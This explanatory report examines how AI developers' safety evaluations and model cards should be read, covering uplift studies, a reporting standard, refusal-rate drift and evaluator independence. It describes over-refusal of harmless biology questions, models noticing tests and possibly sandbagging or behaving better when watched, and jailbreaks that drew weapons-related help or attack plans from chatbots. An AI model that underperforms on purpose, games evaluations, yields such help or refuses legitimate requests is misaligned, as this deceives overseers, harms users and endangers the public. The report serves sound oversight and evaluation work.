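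A developer that reports thousands of suspended accounts may therefore have caught very few would-be attackers. Readers would need to know how many suspensions a reviewer confirmed and, if possible, how many planted test users the monitor missed.

### Ruling a danger out

A test rules out a danger only if a dangerous model would very probably have got a different result. Otherwise, the test has only failed to detect the danger.

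Two model cards can both report "no significant uplift" when one result is much stronger evidence than the other. Suppose that, before an uplift study, there seems to be a 50% chance that a model gives attackers real help. A small study has a 30% chance of detecting that help if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false positive if it doesn't. If the study finds no significant uplift, the chance that the model gives real help falls only to about 42%. If a larger study with a 90% chance of detecting the help and the same false positive rate found none, that chance would fall to about 10%.

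A score well below that of human experts on a knowledge test is fairly good evidence that a model can't replace them, provided that the testers drew out its full ability. But frontier models no longer score that low. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows an early version of the model scoring about 61% on a virology test, counting only the questions it answered, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. With a score that high, the test can no longer rule out that the model could help someone make a weapon, though it doesn't prove that the model would, since laboratory work takes much more than knowledge.

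Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, argued in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that developers tend to skip this step. He wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish test results, often strong ones, but usually don't explain why those results indicate safety. He also accused the companies of failing to draw out their models' full abilities and of sharing too little for outsiders to tell how much this mattered.

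His main example was OpenAI's o3. A companion post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, reviews OpenAI's four tests of the model's biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI said that o3 did well on one test and that this test was close to saturation. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially beat the human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, just below its High threshold. It did not explain how it reached that conclusion or what result would have changed it.

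OpenAI's later precautionary ratings in biology answer part of this criticism, as does Meta's "high risk" rating for Muse Spark. A company that assumes its model is dangerous doesn't need a capability test to prove it harmless. But the company then has to argue that a certain refusal rate makes its safeguards good enough, and that step is now the unexplained one. The criticism still applies wherever a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, as Anthropic does for its CB-2 weapons threshold on the basis of expert judgement.

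A developer could also reply that nobody knows how to turn a test score into a probability of an attack. This is partly true. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far biosecurity tests are from estimating real-world risk. But Stein-Perlman mainly wanted companies to explain how they interpret their results, and a company that has reached a judgement can presumably write down its reasons, which would take much less work than running better tests.

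### A standard for reporting weapons tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for how developers should report tests of chemical and biological ability. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups:

- Threat: which danger the test concerns, which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the ability, and a sample question with an answer.
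- Construction and grading: the number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed.
- Elicitation, or how testers drew out the model's ability: the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and the techniques they used.
- Performance: typical scores, the uncertainty around them, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline: how people did on the same test, or why a human comparison would not make sense.
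- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, what would prove it wrong, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the card. This is a good answer to the usual argument for secrecy, because someone outside the company can check the detail without it being made public.

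STREAM grades only how well a developer reports a test, so a perfect description of a useless test could get full marks. The first version also leaves out uplift studies and red teaming, which supply some of the most important evidence in recent cards.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three model cards from spring 2025. Two people independently scored most of the tests, the whole team settled their disagreements, and each company had a chance to object.

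| Card | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long answers on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three companies partly met the requirement, so each company could improve a lot by copying the others. None met the remaining seven. No company gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete result that would have falsified its conclusion. Stein-Perlman identified much the same gap.

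These were among the most detailed cards of their time, and the companies wrote them before the standard existed. The scores therefore are a better guide to what developers found hard to report in 2025 than to the quality of the much longer cards of late 2026.

The virology test in the o3 card shows how a small change in a test's format can change the result. OpenAI used an easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer, and o1 and o3 both scored 59%. On SecureBio's recommended version, which requires the model to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%. A reader of OpenAI's card would have concluded that virology skills had stalled when they had improved.

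### When a model notices the test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with real users. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make that assumption false. A model that suspects a test may look safer than it is, because it may refuse more harmful requests than usual or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills.

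Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found more evaluation awareness in Muse Spark than in any model it had tested before. In its reasoning, Muse Spark often described scenarios as "alignment tests" and named Apollo. Meta then used another model to search Muse Spark's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, and found them in an average of 17.6% of samples on public tests but only 1.0% on Meta's internal tests. Muse Spark's training data may have included information about the public tests, or the internal tests may have seemed more realistic.

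Meta compared results with and without such signs and found a statistically significant difference in 3 of 20 evaluations. The table shows those three and one where the difference was not significant.

| Evaluation | Samples with signs of suspicion | Result with suspicion | Result without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly declining to guess | 100 of 1,178 | 82% | 57% |
| Making up answers about a missing image | 208 of 2,978 | 14% | 32% |
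| Following the right instruction when several conflict | 621 of 9,131 | 87% | 82% |
| Sycophancy | 3 of 1,319 | 100% | 58% |

In all three significant cases, Muse Spark behaved better when it suspected a test. Any effect on the published averages would be small. Muse Spark voiced suspicion in only 8.5% of the samples in the first row, so even if suspicion caused the whole gap, it raised the overall score by about two percentage points. Suspicion may not have caused the gap at all, because an obvious trick question is easier both to recognise and to answer well.

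But "3 of 20" is less reassuring than it sounds, because some of the other 17 evaluations had no signs of suspicion to compare and others had hardly any. In the sycophancy test, all three results would come out the same way about one time in five even if suspicion had no effect. Meta could not have detected a moderate change from so few samples, so here too, failing to show an effect does not rule one out.

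Muse Spark almost never said it suspected it was being tested when Meta evaluated its dangerous capabilities, and Meta found no credible evidence that it held back on the chemical and biological tests. These results are the most relevant to the weapons rating. But Meta acknowledges that a model could notice a test without writing this down, and that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible.

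Greater awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon has made the problem more pressing. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, argues that alignment assessments are less reliable than developers claim in their cards. It thinks that models probably notice when they are being tested for the ability to act covertly, that testers may not draw out the models' full abilities, and that models could be underperforming on purpose. METR broadly agrees with the developers that the assessments are reliable, but is less certain.

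### Where outside tests agree with developers

Independent testers can't prevent a model from recognising a test, but they can catch mistakes and show whether a developer's figures hold up. SecureBio did both with GPT-6.2 Astra. The modest gains it found in virology and the losses in molecular biology fit OpenAI's own uneven results. Its most important finding was about safeguards. On a set of requests for help in getting past the safety screening of DNA orders, it measured these refusal rates before the release:

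| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Refused |
|---|---|
| Early version, biology classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, biology classifiers off | 100% |
| Versions with full production safeguards | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request with the classifiers off, so the early version had lost a layer of protection. OpenAI supplied the updated version after SecureBio reported the problem. A test of the finished product alone would have given 100% both before and after the repair, so it would not have revealed the problem.

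SecureBio got access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on November 13, four days before the release. It published its summary on December 2, so the first customers did not have it.

Other outside results differ from the developers' because the products have changed. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of the same prompts on the same models. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 46% of the hazardous prompts in one run and 74% in a later one, an increase mostly due to a filter that had started blocking them. Meta's comparison table had listed its refusal rate as 59.2%. All three figures may have been correct when they were measured. Grok 4.7's refusal rate fell from 88.5% in early October 2026 to about 80% a month later. A refusal rate in a card is therefore best read as a measurement of the product on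 the test date, which may not hold later.

The tracking also complicates Anthropic's account of over-refusal. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests, but SecureBio found on October 29 that it answered only 37.3% of benign and borderline biology prompts. A week later, after a change to the safeguards, it answered 56.7%. It refused about 99% of dangerous prompts throughout. Anthropic and SecureBio used different prompts, and Anthropic's result may not include the classifiers, so the findings don't directly contradict each other. Still, a biology teacher who relied on the card would have underestimated how often the model refused harmless questions.

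Gray Swan launched its public tracker in December 2026 with results from 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. It keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Two of the benchmarks measure how often a jailbreak gets help with chemical or biological weapons within one attempt:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
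| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low for deliberate attacks, and they suggest that OpenAI's late repairs to GPT-6.2's jailbreak resistance helped. But they cover only one attempt, and iAfrica, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

Gray Swan's results support Google's claim that Argon resists prompt injection well. Attackers compromised it in 2.3% of cases within 15 attacks, the lowest rate of any model tested. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Because these rates cover up to 15 attacks, a single attack could succeed much less often. If the attacks on Nemotron were independent, a success rate of about 17% per attack would be enough to produce its result.

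Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that four leading chatbots from the spring of 2026 at first refused US government investigators' requests for attack plans, but all four later produced plans the investigators considered viable.

### Who pays the testers and what they can see

The independence of an outside test depends on who runs it. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

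Gray Swan publishes an independence policy with its tracker. According to iAfrica, the company says that it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. That should stop a developer from paying for a better score, but it doesn't remove every conflict. For example, Gray Swan is releasing 12 benchmarks that it developed with Nvidia, whose models it tests, although it still published a very poor result for Nvidia's Nemotron.

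AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and others signed, sets stricter conditions. It says that organisations whose evaluators work inside AI companies should have no "other significant commercial business" with those companies. Running a public tracker is different work, but the rule is still a useful yardstick. Whether Gray Swan would meet it depends on how much its work with developers such as Nvidia is worth.

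Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* is an example of a specific funding disclosure. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. It had carried out no paid evaluations. Readers can use this information to judge whether the combined 38% is too high for an independent evaluator.

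Evaluators' access has improved since September 2026, when several AI companies promised to let them work inside the companies. METR now has "employee-like access" at Anthropic and will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

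Apollo Research's project at OpenAI is the most direct attempt to supply the missing step between results and conclusions. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. A team of six will spend four months on four such claims, including that training did not reward models for working against the company and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so.

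Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.
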